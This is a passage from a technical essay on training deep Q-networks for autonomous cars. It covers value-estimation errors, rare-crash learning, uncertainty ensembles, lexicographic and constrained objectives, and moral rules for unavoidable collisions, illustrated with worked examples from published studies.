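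Double DQN doesn't fix these errors, because they don't come from noise. Lu and colleagues also argue that larger networks, more data and more computing power don't resolve the problem, because every network of fixed size has some combination of choices it can't express. That is true in principle, but a larger network can express more combinations. The proof doesn't establish whether the missing combinations matter for a car whose network has 144,000 weights, so that needs to be tested experimentally.

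Delusional bias can make a learner perform better when it is trained with a different discount factor, γ, from the one used to evaluate it. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a learner trained to maximize only the next reward ends up with a higher total return than one trained to maximize the total return. They also found that changing the training discount factor helped in some Atari games. This is a problem for moral decisions because γ helps to determine how much delay is acceptable to avoid an injury. If engineers adjust γ in training until the car performs well, they should measure that performance with a fixed discount factor that they consider right.

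Lu and colleagues' solution records which choices each value depends on and discards combinations of choices that no available policy can make. They proved that it finds the best policy the formula can express, but only for problems in which a table can list every state. In *ConQUR*, Su, Ooi and colleagues (2020) proposed a simpler method for neural networks, a penalty that pushes the training targets towards choices the network can make together. They also proposed training several networks side by side and searching among them.

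### How common scenes alter rare ones

The network uses the same weights for all states, so training on one state can make a previously correct estimate for another inaccurate, as van Hasselt and colleagues point out. The estimates therefore depend on how many updates each scene receives as well as on what the car experienced there.

Suppose the network computes the value of keeping speed as w₁ on an open street and as w₁ + w₂ on a street with a parked van. The true values are +1 and −2, so the correct weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −3. If both weights are −1 at some point in training, the estimate for the van street is correct at −2, but the estimate for the open street is −1, which is 2 points too low.

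The next updates all come from open streets. With a learning rate of 0.1, each one closes a tenth of the gap between w₁ and 1, and w₂ doesn't change:

| Updates on open streets | Keeping speed on an open street | Keeping speed past the van |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −2.00 |
| 5 | −0.18 | −1.18 |
| 10 | +0.30 | −0.70 |
| 14 | +0.54 | −0.46 |

After 14 updates, keeping speed past the van has a higher estimated value than slowing down, which is valued at −0.5. The car's behaviour in front of vans has changed without it meeting one. The training loss for open streets does not show the mistake, because it has been falling the whole time.

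Experience on the van street can correct the estimate by lowering w₂. Once w₁ has reached 1, halving the remaining error takes about seven updates from that street. If one stored step in 1,000 comes from such a street, the program has to draw about 7,000 steps to make those seven updates. A real network has far more weights and can represent the two streets more separately, but its designers can't easily see which scenes share which weights. They can keep a fixed set of rare scenes out of the training data and check after every round of training how the network ranks the manoeuvres in each. If a ranking changes although the training included no new experience of such scenes, interference is a likely cause.

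## Rare crashes and unfamiliar situations

Crashes are rare, so a DQN seldom trains on them. Designers can replay the few recorded crashes more often or stage extra ones, but both methods can distort the risks the network learns.

### The variance problem

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) showed in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* why rare crashes make it so hard to learn from reward. Suppose a drive without a crash earns about 1 point, and a crash has probability p and costs r points. Crashes then lower the expected return by p × r. If this is far below 1, a reckless policy may score best because it completes more overtakes. For crashes to matter as much as everything else, r has to be about 1/p, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want it to be much larger. The variance of the return is then roughly

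p × r² = p × (1/p)² = 1/p

If one drive in a million ends in a crash, the penalty is a million points and the standard deviation of the return is about 1,000. The average of n drives has a standard error of 1,000/√n, so estimating the expected return to within 0.1 takes (1,000/0.1)², or 100 million drives. At ten seconds each, a thousand simulators running at normal speed would need 12 days. For a crash probability of one in a billion, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use as an example, the penalty would be a billion points and the simulators would need about 32 years. Both times are for evaluating a single policy, and a DQN's policy changes throughout training. Dividing all rewards by a million doesn't help, because it shrinks the differences between good and bad driving by the same factor.

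Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argue that if a drive ends in a crash with probability p, any method that maximises expected reward needs at least 1/p drives, the average number it takes to produce one crash. They therefore want hard safety limits outside the learned part of the system. Their argument holds for ordinary traffic, but a simulator can start a run in the middle of an emergency. In the parked-van example, a car that starts in the fast state F and swerves hits the cyclist three times in ten. Only the step from ordinary driving into danger is still rare, and designers can sometimes estimate its probability separately.

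Another way to give crashes more weight is to train the car to maximise the average of its worst outcomes, such as the worst half. Using the worst half doubles the weight of any crash that happens in less than half of drives. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) tested this method in *Ensemble Quantile Networks* with a simulated truck at a junction with little traffic and a blocked view. The reward was 10 points for crossing and −10 for a collision. A standard DQN drove through at full speed and crashed in 10.7% of test runs. A network that learned from the worst half of outcomes crashed in 0.1%, but took 24 seconds to cross instead of 16. This worked because crashes were common in the simulator. If only one drive in a million ended in a crash, doubling the weight of crashes would hardly change the policy.

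### Few crashes in the replay buffer

If one stored step in 10,000 is a crash, a random batch of 64 steps has about a 0.6% chance of containing a crash (1 − 0.9999⁶⁴). On average, more than 150 updates pass between batches that include one. A buffer of 100,000 steps holds about ten crashes, and with one update per driving step, the program draws each of them about 64 times before a newer step replaces it. The network may learn incidental details of those ten crashes, such as the colour of a parked car in the camera image. If crashes are ten times rarer, the buffer contains none 37% of the time.

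### Prioritised replay and its bias

In *prioritised replay*, a step's priority is usually the size of its error. The probability of drawing a step is proportional to its priority raised to a power α. With α = 1, a step with an error of 80 is drawn 40 times as often as a step with an error of 2. With α = 0, all steps are equally likely.

*Prioritized Experience Replay* points out that replaying some experiences more often than others changes the values the estimates converge to. In state F, swerving hits the cyclist in three cases out of ten. If the program replays each hit five times as often as each miss, the network trains on 15 hits for every 7 misses, so it learns a risk of 15/22, or about 0.68, instead of 0.3. The estimate for swerving then falls from −30 to about −68.

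If hits on the child are also replayed five times as often, the value of braking falls from −60 to −88 and swerving still looks better. But if the program replays only hits on the cyclist more often, braking stays at −60 and the car brakes, which doubles the chance of hitting someone. The uneven replay acts like a higher penalty for hitting the cyclist, although nobody decided to set one. Designers who prioritise accidents in replay, as Qian and colleagues did, should therefore check whether accidents involving different groups of road users get the same priority.

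*Importance weights* correct the bias by making the updates from frequently drawn steps smaller:

weight of step i = (1 / (N × P(i)))^β

N is the number of stored steps and P(i) is the probability of drawing step i. *Prioritized Sequence Experience Replay* (2019) notes that the correction is complete when β = 1. Each hit in the example then counts a fifth as much as a miss, so the 15 hits count as 3 and the estimated risk is 3/10 again. With β = 0.5, the estimate is still too high, at 0.49.

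According to *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), the correction makes the network learn more slowly from the steps that the program prioritizes. As a compromise, developers usually start with a small β and raise it to 1 by the end of training. This conflicts with the common practice of keeping the best-performing policy from the middle of a run, because that policy may come from a time when β was still below 1 and the correction was incomplete.

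Li and Okhrin measured what prioritised replay contributes to ethical driving. The recorded risk to others was usually close to zero, with occasional spikes, so their program gave priority to steps where it had predicted the reward or the risk badly. They tested the trained cars on 75 recorded traffic scenes kept out of training. Under the strictest of three risk limits, the average risk to other road users was 0.071 with prioritised replay and 0.165 without it. It was also lower with prioritised replay under the other two limits (0.088 against 0.139, and 0.099 against 0.134).

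Prioritised replay helped less consistently when Li and Okhrin trained the car to protect only itself. Under the middle limit, it raised the risk to others from 0.128 to 0.157. These figures are estimates from a harm model rather than injury counts, and the learning method is not a DQN. The results still make it plausible that a moral driving agent learns too little from uniform replay.

### Staged emergencies

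Designers can also stage emergencies in the simulator. Starting more runs in state F, with the child already in the road, doesn't change the correct Q-values, because a Q-value depends on what follows a state, not on how often the state occurs. But making the child step out more often does change the correct Q-values for the earlier choice of speed.

In a hypothetical example, a child steps out once in every 1,000 times a car passes on a real street, but once in every ten in the simulator. The penalty for a hit is 100 points in both.

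| Choice before the van | Value at the real rate | Value at the staged rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.97 | −2 |
| Slow down | −0.005 | −0.5 |

Under the designers' reward, the car should keep its speed on this street, but it learns to slow down. The staged rate affects its choice of speed exactly as raising the penalty to 10,000 points would at the real rate. Some designers may welcome the extra caution, but they should openly raise the penalty to get it. Staging can also shift risk between people. A car that trains with many children on the right and few cyclists on the left will learn to drive too far to the left, closer to the cyclists.

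Importance weights can correct this too if the designers know both rates. A staged pass with a child would count for 0.001/0.1, or 0.01, and a pass without one for 0.999/0.9, or 1.11. But designers can often do little more than guess the real rate for a particular kind of street.

Researchers can also stage the behaviour of other drivers. Hoel and colleagues made the simulated cars ignore the truck at the junction, even when the truck failed to give way, to make differences between methods easier to see. This is reasonable for a comparison, but the resulting crash rates cannot serve as forecasts. The truck is also trained only among drivers who never brake for it.

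### New roads and unexpected drivers

A trained DQN also returns Q-values for situations that were not in its training. Isele and colleagues took DQNs trained on one kind of junction and tested them on other kinds without further training. Each DQN had trained on 25,000 simulated runs and could choose only to wait or go. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the car reached its goal.

| Trained on | Right turn | Left turn | Left turn across two lanes | Crossing six busy lanes |
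|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | 99.0 | 87.7 | 70.1 | 58.7 |
| Left turn | 98.5 | 96.3 | 76.3 | 60.7 |
| Left turn across two lanes | 81.1 | 76.8 | 91.7 | 72.3 |

The DQN trained on left turns handled right turns almost perfectly, but the one trained on right turns did less well on left turns. The network trained to cross two lanes did worse at simple turns, so more complicated training did not improve performance on every task. The failures include timeouts as well as crashes.

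Other vehicles can behave in unfamiliar ways even on a road the DQN was trained on. In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) trained a simulated truck on a one-way motorway where the other vehicles drove at 15 to 35 m/s. They then placed a stationary vehicle in the truck's lane, with slower traffic blocking the next lane. The truck was travelling at 25 m/s and could detect the obstacle from 200 metres away. Its strongest braking, 4 m/s², would have stopped it in 78 metres, but the DQN braked too late and crashed. In another scene, the truck pulled out in front of a car approaching from behind at 55 m/s. These are single examples chosen to illustrate the problem, so they don't establish how often a DQN fails in this way.

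Human reactions can change which manoeuvre is better in a dilemma. The 0.3 chance of hitting the cyclist in state F might come from a simulator in which cyclists always ride straight on. If real cyclists also swerve when they see the child, the chance could be 0.1 or 0.7. Above 0.6, braking is the better choice, but the car would still swerve.

### Missed and misclassified pedestrians

Perception errors cause a different problem because they can make a dangerous situation look familiar. If the cameras miss the child, the DQN receives the familiar state of an empty street. Suppose that perception misses her one time in five, and that a car that hasn't detected her hits her 90% of the time. If a car slows down before the van and brakes when it detects her, its probability of hitting her when she is present is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.22. This results in 22 hits per 1,000 passes, while a simulator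 with perfect detection would report 5.

Misclassification can make the network apply the wrong penalty. If the perception system assigns an 80% probability to a crouching child being a cardboard box, it may report only a box. Suppose the penalty for hitting a box is 1 point, and swerving is worth −3 because the next lane is almost empty. In state F, a braking car still hits the object 60% of the time, so the network values braking at −0.6 and chooses it over swerving. But braking is worth −60 if the object is a child. With a 20% chance of that, its expected value is 0.2 × (−60) + 0.8 × (−0.6), or about −12.5, so the car should swerve. Designers can reduce this problem by including the classification probabilities in the state and by training with simulated perception errors at realistic rates.

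Tests with perfect detection can't show how much such errors matter. Li and Okhrin, for instance, assume a reliable perception system so they can study decisions separately. This is sensible, but a low risk in their tests doesn't mean a low risk for a complete car.

### From the simulator to the road

Physical differences between the simulator and the road can also change which action is best. If a wet road reduces a car's braking from 8 to 4 m/s², its stopping distance from 50 km/h doubles from 12 to 24 metres. A DQN trained only on dry roads would estimate the value of braking as if the car could stop well before a child 18 metres ahead, but on the wet road the car would hit her at about 25 km/h.

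Designers can vary road grip during training. But unless the state includes an estimate of the grip, the network has to learn one average value for wet and dry roads, which may be wrong for both.

Isele and colleagues made a limited check of the gap between simulator and road. They recorded traffic at a T-junction in Mountain View, California, with a real car's laser scanners and found that the inputs looked similar to the simulated ones. This is encouraging, but similar inputs don't guarantee similar driving. Hoel and colleagues tested their trained networks only in simulation, as did Li and Okhrin, so their results don't measure how much safety is lost on a real road.

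### Ten networks instead of one

Designers can't foresee every situation, so it would help if the car could detect when its Q-values are unreliable. In the motorway study, Hoel and colleagues used an *ensemble* of ten networks that learn the same task separately. Each network has its own replay buffer, which stores each new step with probability 0.5, so the networks learn from partly different data. In every training run, one randomly chosen network drives the car.

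Each network also contains a second network with random weights that never change, and the Q-value is the sum of a trained part and a multiple of this fixed part. Suppose the fixed parts of two networks contribute +5 and −5 in a familiar state where the true value is −2. Training moves the trained parts to −7 and +3, so both totals are −2. In an unfamiliar state, training hasn't cancelled the fixed parts, so the totals differ widely.

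After training, the car averages the ten Q-values for each action. It rejects an action if the standard deviation of those values divided by their mean exceeds a threshold. If it rejects every action, it takes a *fallback action*, which on the motorway meant staying in lane and braking at 4 m/s². Hoel and colleagues set the threshold at 0.02 because the ratio had settled at about 0.01 in ordinary test runs.

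The ensemble's ratio exceeded the threshold as soon as the stationary vehicle came into range, and the truck stopped in time. With the speeding car behind it, the truck braked gently instead of changing lanes and overtook only after the car had passed. In scenes with oncoming traffic, the ratio was above 0.2, ten times the threshold. Training the ensemble took 72 hours on a desktop computer, compared with 36 for a single DQN.

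Dividing the standard deviation by the mean is risky for moral driving. If the ten values for slowing down before the van average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, the absolute ratio is 2. If the values for swerving in state F average −30 with the same standard deviation, the ratio is only 0.03. A single threshold could therefore reject the safe action and accept the dangerous one. Hoel and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by using the variance alone.

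Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) made stronger claims for junctions in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*. They reported that the fallback removed all collisions in familiar traffic and most collisions when other cars drove at up to 20 m/s, even though the highest desired speed in training was 12 m/s. The ensemble members also disagreed about some rare situations within the training traffic, which could help designers decide what to add to the simulator.

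However, each test used only 100 different runs. If 100 independent runs produce no crashes, the true crash rate could still be as high as 3%. The fallback could also brake at up to 10 m/s², while the DQN's normal actions were limited to 5 m/s² and had to build up gradually. Some of the improvement may therefore come from stronger braking. A fairer test would let the ordinary DQN brake as hard as the fallback.

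### Chance and ignorance

Disagreement between networks measures *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of experience and shrinks with more training. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance, such as whether a car will emerge from behind a building, and more training can't remove it. The ensemble quantile network (EQN) of Hoel and colleagues estimates both. Each of its ten networks predicts a range of possible returns for every action. EQN averages these predictions and uses the spread of the resulting range to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. It estimates epistemic uncertainty from how much the expected return varies between networks.

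Hoel and colleagues tested the EQN at a junction with heavy traffic. When either kind of uncertainty exceeded its limit, the truck fell back to stopping before the junction. They averaged the results over five training runs, each tested on the same 1,000 situations.

| Method | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| EQN without limits | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| EQN with a limit on chance | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
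| EQN with the same limit on chance and a limit on ignorance | 0.0% | 48.9 s |
| EQN with a stricter limit on chance alone | 0.0% | 71.1 s |

Most of the improvement over the standard DQN came before the truck used any fallback, and it added almost no time to the crossing. Removing the last collisions made the crossing take about 50% longer. Limiting the uncertainty due to lack of knowledge removed them with much less added time than a stricter limit on the uncertainty due to chance.

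In a separate test with an ensemble that estimated only the uncertainty due to lack of training, Hoel and colleagues raised the top speed of the other cars from 15 to 25 m/s. Collisions rose sharply when there was no limit on this uncertainty, but a strict limit cut them almost to zero. The strict limit also made more runs time out, because the truck waited too long. On a real road, a vehicle that waits indefinitely at a junction may lead other drivers to take risks to get around it.

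### Is any fallback safe in a dilemma?

By definition, no fallback can be safe in a dilemma. Hoel and colleagues' truck needed 37.5 metres to stop before the junction when travelling at 15 m/s with braking of at most 3 m/s². If it was closer than that, the fallback was to follow the network's recommendation, however uncertain that recommendation was.

Making braking in lane the fallback in every case is a moral choice. In state F, braking doubles the total risk and moves it from the cyclist to the child. Designers might still prefer braking because it is predictable and lowers the speed of impact, but they would have to defend that choice as they would a reward.

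Uncertainty limits don't reliably pick out dilemmas either. If ten networks have been trained on state F thousands of times, their estimates may all show that both options are terrible, so the limit on ignorance isn't exceeded. A limit on chance restricts how unpredictable an outcome can be, regardless of how bad it is. With a 100-point penalty for hitting someone, a manoeuvre with a 30% chance of doing so has a standard deviation of 46 points, while one with a 99% chance has a standard deviation of only 10. A limit of 20 points would therefore reject the manoeuvre with the 30% risk and accept the one with the 99% risk.

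A fallback is most useful before the dilemma begins. In one of the junction runs, the car braked too late and reached what Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg call "an impossible situation". The ensemble's uncertainty had risen beforehand. When the uncertainty threshold was switched on, the car braked early enough to avoid the crash. In the parked-van example, the car would similarly slow down before reaching the van whenever the networks disagree.

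False alarms limit how cautious the threshold can be. If a car decides four times a second and a false alarm triggers hard braking once in every 1,000 decisions, it will brake hard about every four minutes. That would endanger a motorcyclist behind it, so slowing gently at the first sign of disagreement is a better fallback in ordinary traffic. Slowing gently also takes more distance, which is another reason to detect unfamiliar situations early.

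### Small changes to the input

A change in the input that a person would hardly notice can make a DQN choose a different action. The cause may be sensor noise or someone who deliberately alters what the car's cameras record. The car is most vulnerable when two actions have similar Q-values. Suppose that moving a pedestrian by one metre in the input changes each Q-value by at most 10 points. One value can rise while the other falls, so the difference between them can change by up to 20 points. A position error of more than 7.5 centimetres could then reverse the 1.5-point difference between keeping speed and slowing down. Reversing the 30-point difference in state F would take an error of more than 1.5 metres.

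An ensemble may not detect the problem, because networks trained on similar data can make the same mistake. One common defence is to train on deliberately altered inputs, which mainly helps against the kinds of alteration included in training. Another is to calculate how far the Q-values can move for any input within a given distance of the original. If the range for the best action doesn't overlap with those for the other actions, no change within that distance can alter the decision. These calculations become difficult for large networks and often give ranges too wide to be useful.

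Making a network less sensitive can also make it less accurate. Near the car's stopping distance, the right manoeuvre may change within a metre or two. A defence that forces the network to treat those distances alike would protect it from measurement errors, but the car would make the wrong manoeuvre at some of those distances.

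## Keeping moral requirements apart from the driving score

Even a perfectly accurate Q-value doesn't show what kind of outcome it reflects. A value of −30 may mean a 30% chance of a harm scored at −100, such as a broken leg, or a 3% chance of one scored at −1,000, such as a death. A DQN that combines everything into one score treats the two as equal. Enough small gains can also outweigh a grave harm in that score. If passing the parked van at full speed adds 1 point and a hit subtracts 100, then 101 fast passes outweigh one hit.

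Such trade-offs aren't always wrong, since every speed limit above walking pace allows some injuries to shorten journeys. But many people think that serious harm should restrict what a car may do to save time, rather than be one more factor to weigh. Researchers have tried several ways to build this into a learning system, but each still requires somebody to choose a number for how much harm is acceptable.

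### Safety first, then progress

*Lexicographic* choice ranks actions the way a dictionary orders words, using the second criterion only to break ties on the first. The car learns one set of Q-values for safety and another for progress, and it uses progress only to choose among the safest actions. Exact ties are rare, so under a strict order a one-in-a-billion difference in crash risk would outweigh any delay, and the car would often stay parked. *Thresholded* lexicographic choice avoids this by treating all actions that are safe enough as tied.

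Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a DQN that works this way. An action stays on the list if its safety value is close enough to that of the safest action:

Q_safety(s, a) ≥ max Q_safety(s, a′) − slack

In the parked-van example, the safety values count only hits, so keeping speed is worth −3 and slowing down −0.5. With a slack of 2 points, the cut-off is −2.5, which rules out keeping speed, so the car slows down whether progress earns 1 point or 1,000. With a slack of 3 points, the cut-off is −3.5 and both actions are allowed, so the car keeps its speed even if this saves only a tenth of a second. The car never takes more risk than the slack allows, however much progress it would gain, but it will take that much risk for even the smallest gain. The slack is therefore as much a moral choice as the penalty in a weighted sum.

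The slack also applies again at every decision, so the losses can add up. Li and Czarnecki give the slack divided by 1 − γ as the limit on the total loss. They trained with a slack of 0.2 and a crash penalty of 1. At γ = 0.99, the limit would be 20, or 20 times the crash penalty, which is too high to be a useful guarantee.

### Why small errors break the order

With a slack of 2 points, keeping speed misses the cut-off by half a point. If the network overestimates the safety value of keeping speed by slightly more than that, the action gets onto the list, and the car chooses it because it is faster. With a single Q-value for everything, the same error would not change the choice, because slowing down leads by 1.5 points.

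A very small slack has the opposite problem. If two actions are equally safe but their estimates differ by 0.2, a car with a slack of 0.1 ignores progress and chooses based on a random error. The slack has to be larger than the gap that the network's usual errors can create between equally safe actions, but smaller than any difference in harm that matters. Sometimes no number meets both conditions. If each estimate can be wrong by 1.5 points, that gap can reach 3 points, which is more than the real difference of 2.5 points between keeping speed and slowing down.

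An older version of the method, published by Zoltán Gábor and colleagues in 1998, caps the safety values at a fixed threshold, so that all actions at the cap count as equally safe. Li and Czarnecki explain that small estimation errors in a DQN can break these ties. Suppose the cap is −0.2, γ is 0.99 and an action leads to a safe state whose value is also at the cap. The target is 0.99 × (−0.2) = −0.198, and the cap correctly lowers it to −0.2. But if the network estimates the next state's value as −0.203, the target is −0.201, and the action no longer ties with the other safe ones. An error of about 0.002 is enough to cause this, so Li and Czarnecki measure the slack from the best current estimate instead.

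### Tests with cars and pedestrians

Li and Czarnecki tested their method at a simulated junction of a major and a minor road. The car had four objectives in a fixed order: making only valid lane changes, avoiding collisions, obeying traffic rules, and driving quickly and comfortably. DQNs learned the collision and traffic-rule objectives, and hand-written rules covered the other two. Another version learned a separate safety value for each surrounding vehicle and used the lowest one. The table gives the results for 1,000 random episodes.

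| Method | Collisions | Failures to yield | Turns from the wrong lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DQN with a weighted sum | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Lexicographic DQN | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Lexicographic DQN with a value per vehicle | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

The lexicographic DQN had two thirds fewer collisions than the single DQN, but the fixed order may not be the only reason. It also had the hand-written rules, and each of its networks had a simpler task. Li and Czarnecki tried other weights for the single DQN and found none that were significantly better, though they acknowledge that good weights might exist. The test involved no pedestrians, and the lexicographic DQN still crashed in 3.6% of episodes, which is far from safe.

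Learning a value for each road user is also interesting for moral reasons. In the earlier example with a pedestrian, a passenger and a cyclist, no reasonable weighted sum led the car to the path with the lowest individual risk. If the car had a value for each person and judged each manoeuvre by the lowest of these values, it would take that path.

However, this can go wrong at earlier decisions. Suppose training updates each person's value as if the car will later do whatever is best for that person. In the fast state F, swerving spares the child and braking spares the cyclist, so each has a best value of 0. Keeping speed past the van then looks safe for both, even though the car can't both swerve and brake. To avoid this, designers have to train each value on the manoeuvre the car would actually make.

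*Navigation In Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deshpande, Vaufreydaz and Spalanzani, 2021) applied the lexicographic method to streets with up to 30 pedestrians near the car. One DQN learned safety from a grid of the surroundings, and the other learned to keep up speed, with only the car's own speed as input. The car could accelerate, slow down, brake or hold its speed, but it couldn't swerve.

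Deshpande and colleagues tested two network designs, each in a familiar environment and in new ones, with 100 episodes per test. Their lexicographic cars had no collisions in about 400 episodes, while cars with a single DQN had 11, at rates of 2% to 4% per test. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The lexicographic cars were also faster, averaging 5.5 to 6.0 m/s compared with 3.4 to 5.1 m/s. But Deshpande and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so training the networks again could give different results.

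The slack is a percentage of the best value, which works badly for penalties. If the safest action is worth −10 and the cut-off is 90% of that, the cut-off is −9, and even the safest action falls below it. The program then keeps only the safest action, so the speed network has no influence.

### A limit on expected harm

*Constrained learning* leaves the driving score alone and adds a limit on harm. After each step, the car receives a reward for driving and a separate cost for harm. The task is to

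maximise J(π) subject to D(π) ≤ η

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π, D(π) is its expected discounted total cost and η is the limit. A common method turns the limit into a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and solves

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ [D(π) − η]

The program improves the policy using the current penalty weight λ, then raises λ if the policy exceeds the limit or lowers λ if the policy stays below the limit. It repeats these steps until λ and the policy settle.

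Suppose the designers in the parked-van example allow one hit per 100 passes, so η = 0.01. A car that keeps its speed causes 0.03 hits per pass, and one that slows down causes 0.005. While the car keeps its speed, it exceeds the limit and λ rises. At λ = 40, the penalty for the 0.025 extra hits equals the 1 point of progress gained by keeping speed, the same tipping point as in the weighted sum. Above 40, the car slows down, so its hit rate drops below the limit and λ falls again.

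The car gets the highest score within the limit by keeping its speed in one pass out of five, since 0.2 × 0.03 + 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.01. A DQN can't produce this mixture because it always takes the action with the highest value, so it either exceeds the limit or leaves part of it unused. The mixture would also be hard to defend, since the car would drive fast past one van in five just because the limit allowed it.

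Designers can state a limit in injuries per million kilometres, which the public and regulators can understand and debate. Only people who know the rest of the reward can interpret a penalty of 40 points.

### Li and Okhrin's ethical cost

The limit in Li and Okhrin's system applies to an ethical cost. For every person near the car, they multiply the probability of a collision by its estimated harm to get that person's risk. The cost has three parts, each with its own weight:

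- the average risk
- the average difference in risk between any two people
- the worst harm that any possible collision would cause, however unlikely it is

In the example with the wall, braking, steering into the wall and the third path have average risks of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.09. The average differences are 0.20, 0.13 and 0.01. With equal weights, they add up to 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, so the third path has the lowest cost. The worst harm is a death in all three cases, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

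The part about differences faces a well-known philosophical objection, the levelling-down objection. Suppose a pedestrian has a risk of 0.10 and a passenger has none. The average is 0.05 and the difference is 0.10, so the cost is 0.15. If the car raises the passenger's risk to 0.10 as well, the average becomes 0.10 and the difference 0, so the cost falls to 0.10 although nobody is safer. In this example, designers can prevent this fall by giving the difference less than half the weight of the average.

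Li and Okhrin compared limiting the cost with including it in the reward as a penalty. They also trained a "selfish" car that considered only the risk to itself. The table gives average estimated risks in the 75 test scenes. Sets of three numbers are for the strictest, middle and loosest limits.

| Training | Risk to others | Risk to the car itself |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving reward | 0.398 | 0.082 |
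| Ethical cost as a penalty in the reward | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Limit on the ethical cost | 0.071, 0.088, 0.099 | 0.029, 0.031, 0.031 |
| Limit on the selfish cost | 0.099, 0.157, 0.119 | 0.041, 0.044, 0.025 |

The limit did better than the penalty, but the results don't show that the limit was the reason. Without prioritised replay, the car with the limit posed about as much risk to others as the car with the penalty. A heavier penalty might also have worked better. Li and Okhrin also kept some harm in the driving score, since the car still lost 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and gained 25 for reaching its destination.

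They also conclude that protecting others makes the car itself safer, but this was true only under the two stricter limits. Under the loosest one, the selfish car had the lower risk to itself. In one test scene, the ordinary car squeezed past a cyclist on a narrow road with oncoming traffic, while the car with the ethical limit stayed behind the cyclist. Staying behind is plainly better driving, and no dilemma arises.

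Setting a limit doesn't guarantee that the car will keep to it. In training with the loosest limit, only Li and Okhrin's full system met it. The versions without prioritised replay or without a memory of past steps did not.

### Bad cases behind a good average

A car that meets its limit can still be very dangerous in particular places, because the limit applies to an average. Suppose a car passes 1,000 vans. At 990 of them its chance of hitting someone is 0.001, and at the other ten it is 0.9. The average is 0.00999, which is within a limit of 0.01. Designers could set separate limits for different kinds of street or road user, but each extra limit needs its own penalty weight and enough data to estimate the harm.

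Another remedy is to judge each action by the average of its worst outcomes, called *conditional value at risk*, as Hoel and colleagues did for their truck. A distributional DQN can estimate this value. A 30% chance of losing 100 points and a 3% chance of losing 1,000 both average −30 points. In the worst 5% of cases, however, the first loses an average of 100 points and the second an average of 600, because it loses 1,000 in three cases out of five and nothing in the other two. A car that compares these worst-case averages will avoid the small chance of a death.

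The ranking depends heavily on what share of outcomes counts as the worst. If it is the worst half, as in the truck study, both options average −60 and the method ranks them equally. If the share is small, the score can stop reflecting how likely a harm is. In state F, braking hits the child 60% of the time and swerving hits the cyclist 30% of the time, each with a penalty of 100 points. The worst 10% of outcomes average −100 for both, so the method doesn't favour swerving even though it is half as likely to hit someone. Designers can reduce this problem by combining the average of all outcomes with the average of the worst ones, but they then have to choose a weight for each.

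A distribution over a single combined return still mixes harm with progress, so the network has to predict a separate distribution for harm. The rarest outcomes matter most to this method but are the hardest to learn.

### Changing the rule in a dilemma

Designers can also use a driving score for ordinary driving and apply a moral rule only when a crash is unavoidable. *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (de Moura, Chatila and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner that does this. The planner calculates its choices from a known model instead of learning them, but a DQN with a separate harm value for each person could use the same rules.

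In normal driving, the planner discards actions that cause a collision and picks the best of the rest by a score for progress, traffic rules and distance from others. If every action leads to a collision, it compares the expected harm to each road user instead. Harm is the change in a person's speed in the collision, multiplied by a factor for physical vulnerability. de Moura and colleagues tested three moral rules:

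- The *utilitarian* rule picks the action with the smallest total harm.
- The *contractarian* rule, based on Rawls, starts from the action that spreads harm most evenly. It then reduces the largest individual harm, provided that nobody ends up worse off than under that action.
- The *egalitarian* rule multiplies each person's harm by the squared distance from the average harm, adds up the results and picks the smallest total.

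In the simulated test, two pedestrians step into the road, the car moves into the opposite lane to avoid them, and a vehicle suddenly appears in front of it. The car hits a pedestrian under all three rules, though at different speeds.

| Rule | Expected harm to the two pedestrians | Expected harm to the car and the oncoming vehicle | Speed when it hits the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 3.90 and 0 | 0.36 and 0.69 | 3.1 m/s |
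| Contractarian | 4.38 and 4.00 | 0.38 and 0.73 | 4.0 m/s |
| Egalitarian | 4.91 and 4.60 | 0.43 and 0.82 | 4.5 m/s |

Under the egalitarian rule, the car accelerates towards both pedestrians because this makes their harms more equal. de Moura and colleagues acknowledge that the result is worse than the other two and suggest a different formula.

The utilitarian result is better even by the standards of the other rules, so the formula is not the only problem. Its largest individual harm is 3.90, compared with 4.38 under the contractarian rule, and its harms are more evenly spread, with a standard deviation of 1.56 instead of 1.83. By the egalitarian formula it scores about 28, compared with 46 for the action selected under the egalitarian rule. This is probably because the planner applies its rule step by step. An action's expected harm depends on which action the same rule selects at the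 next step, so one poor choice later can cause the planner to miss a good plan. The test therefore compares three computer programs more than three moral theories, and it uses only one scene.

A switching rule also depends on recognising a dilemma, and a dilemma can result from planning too few steps ahead. De Moura and colleagues' planner looked two seconds ahead. In one run without a moral rule, it began to steer around a pedestrian, ran out of room because of an oncoming car and hit a wall. With one more step of planning, it found a safe path, but the total computing time rose from 60 to 802 seconds.

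A DQN rarely predicts a crash with certainty, so it would need a threshold for what counts as a dilemma. If every action must have at least a 25% chance of hitting someone, state F is a dilemma. If the threshold is 35%, it isn't, because swerving has a 30% chance, and the car would decide by its ordinary score. A small prediction error near the threshold can therefore change the basis for the decision.

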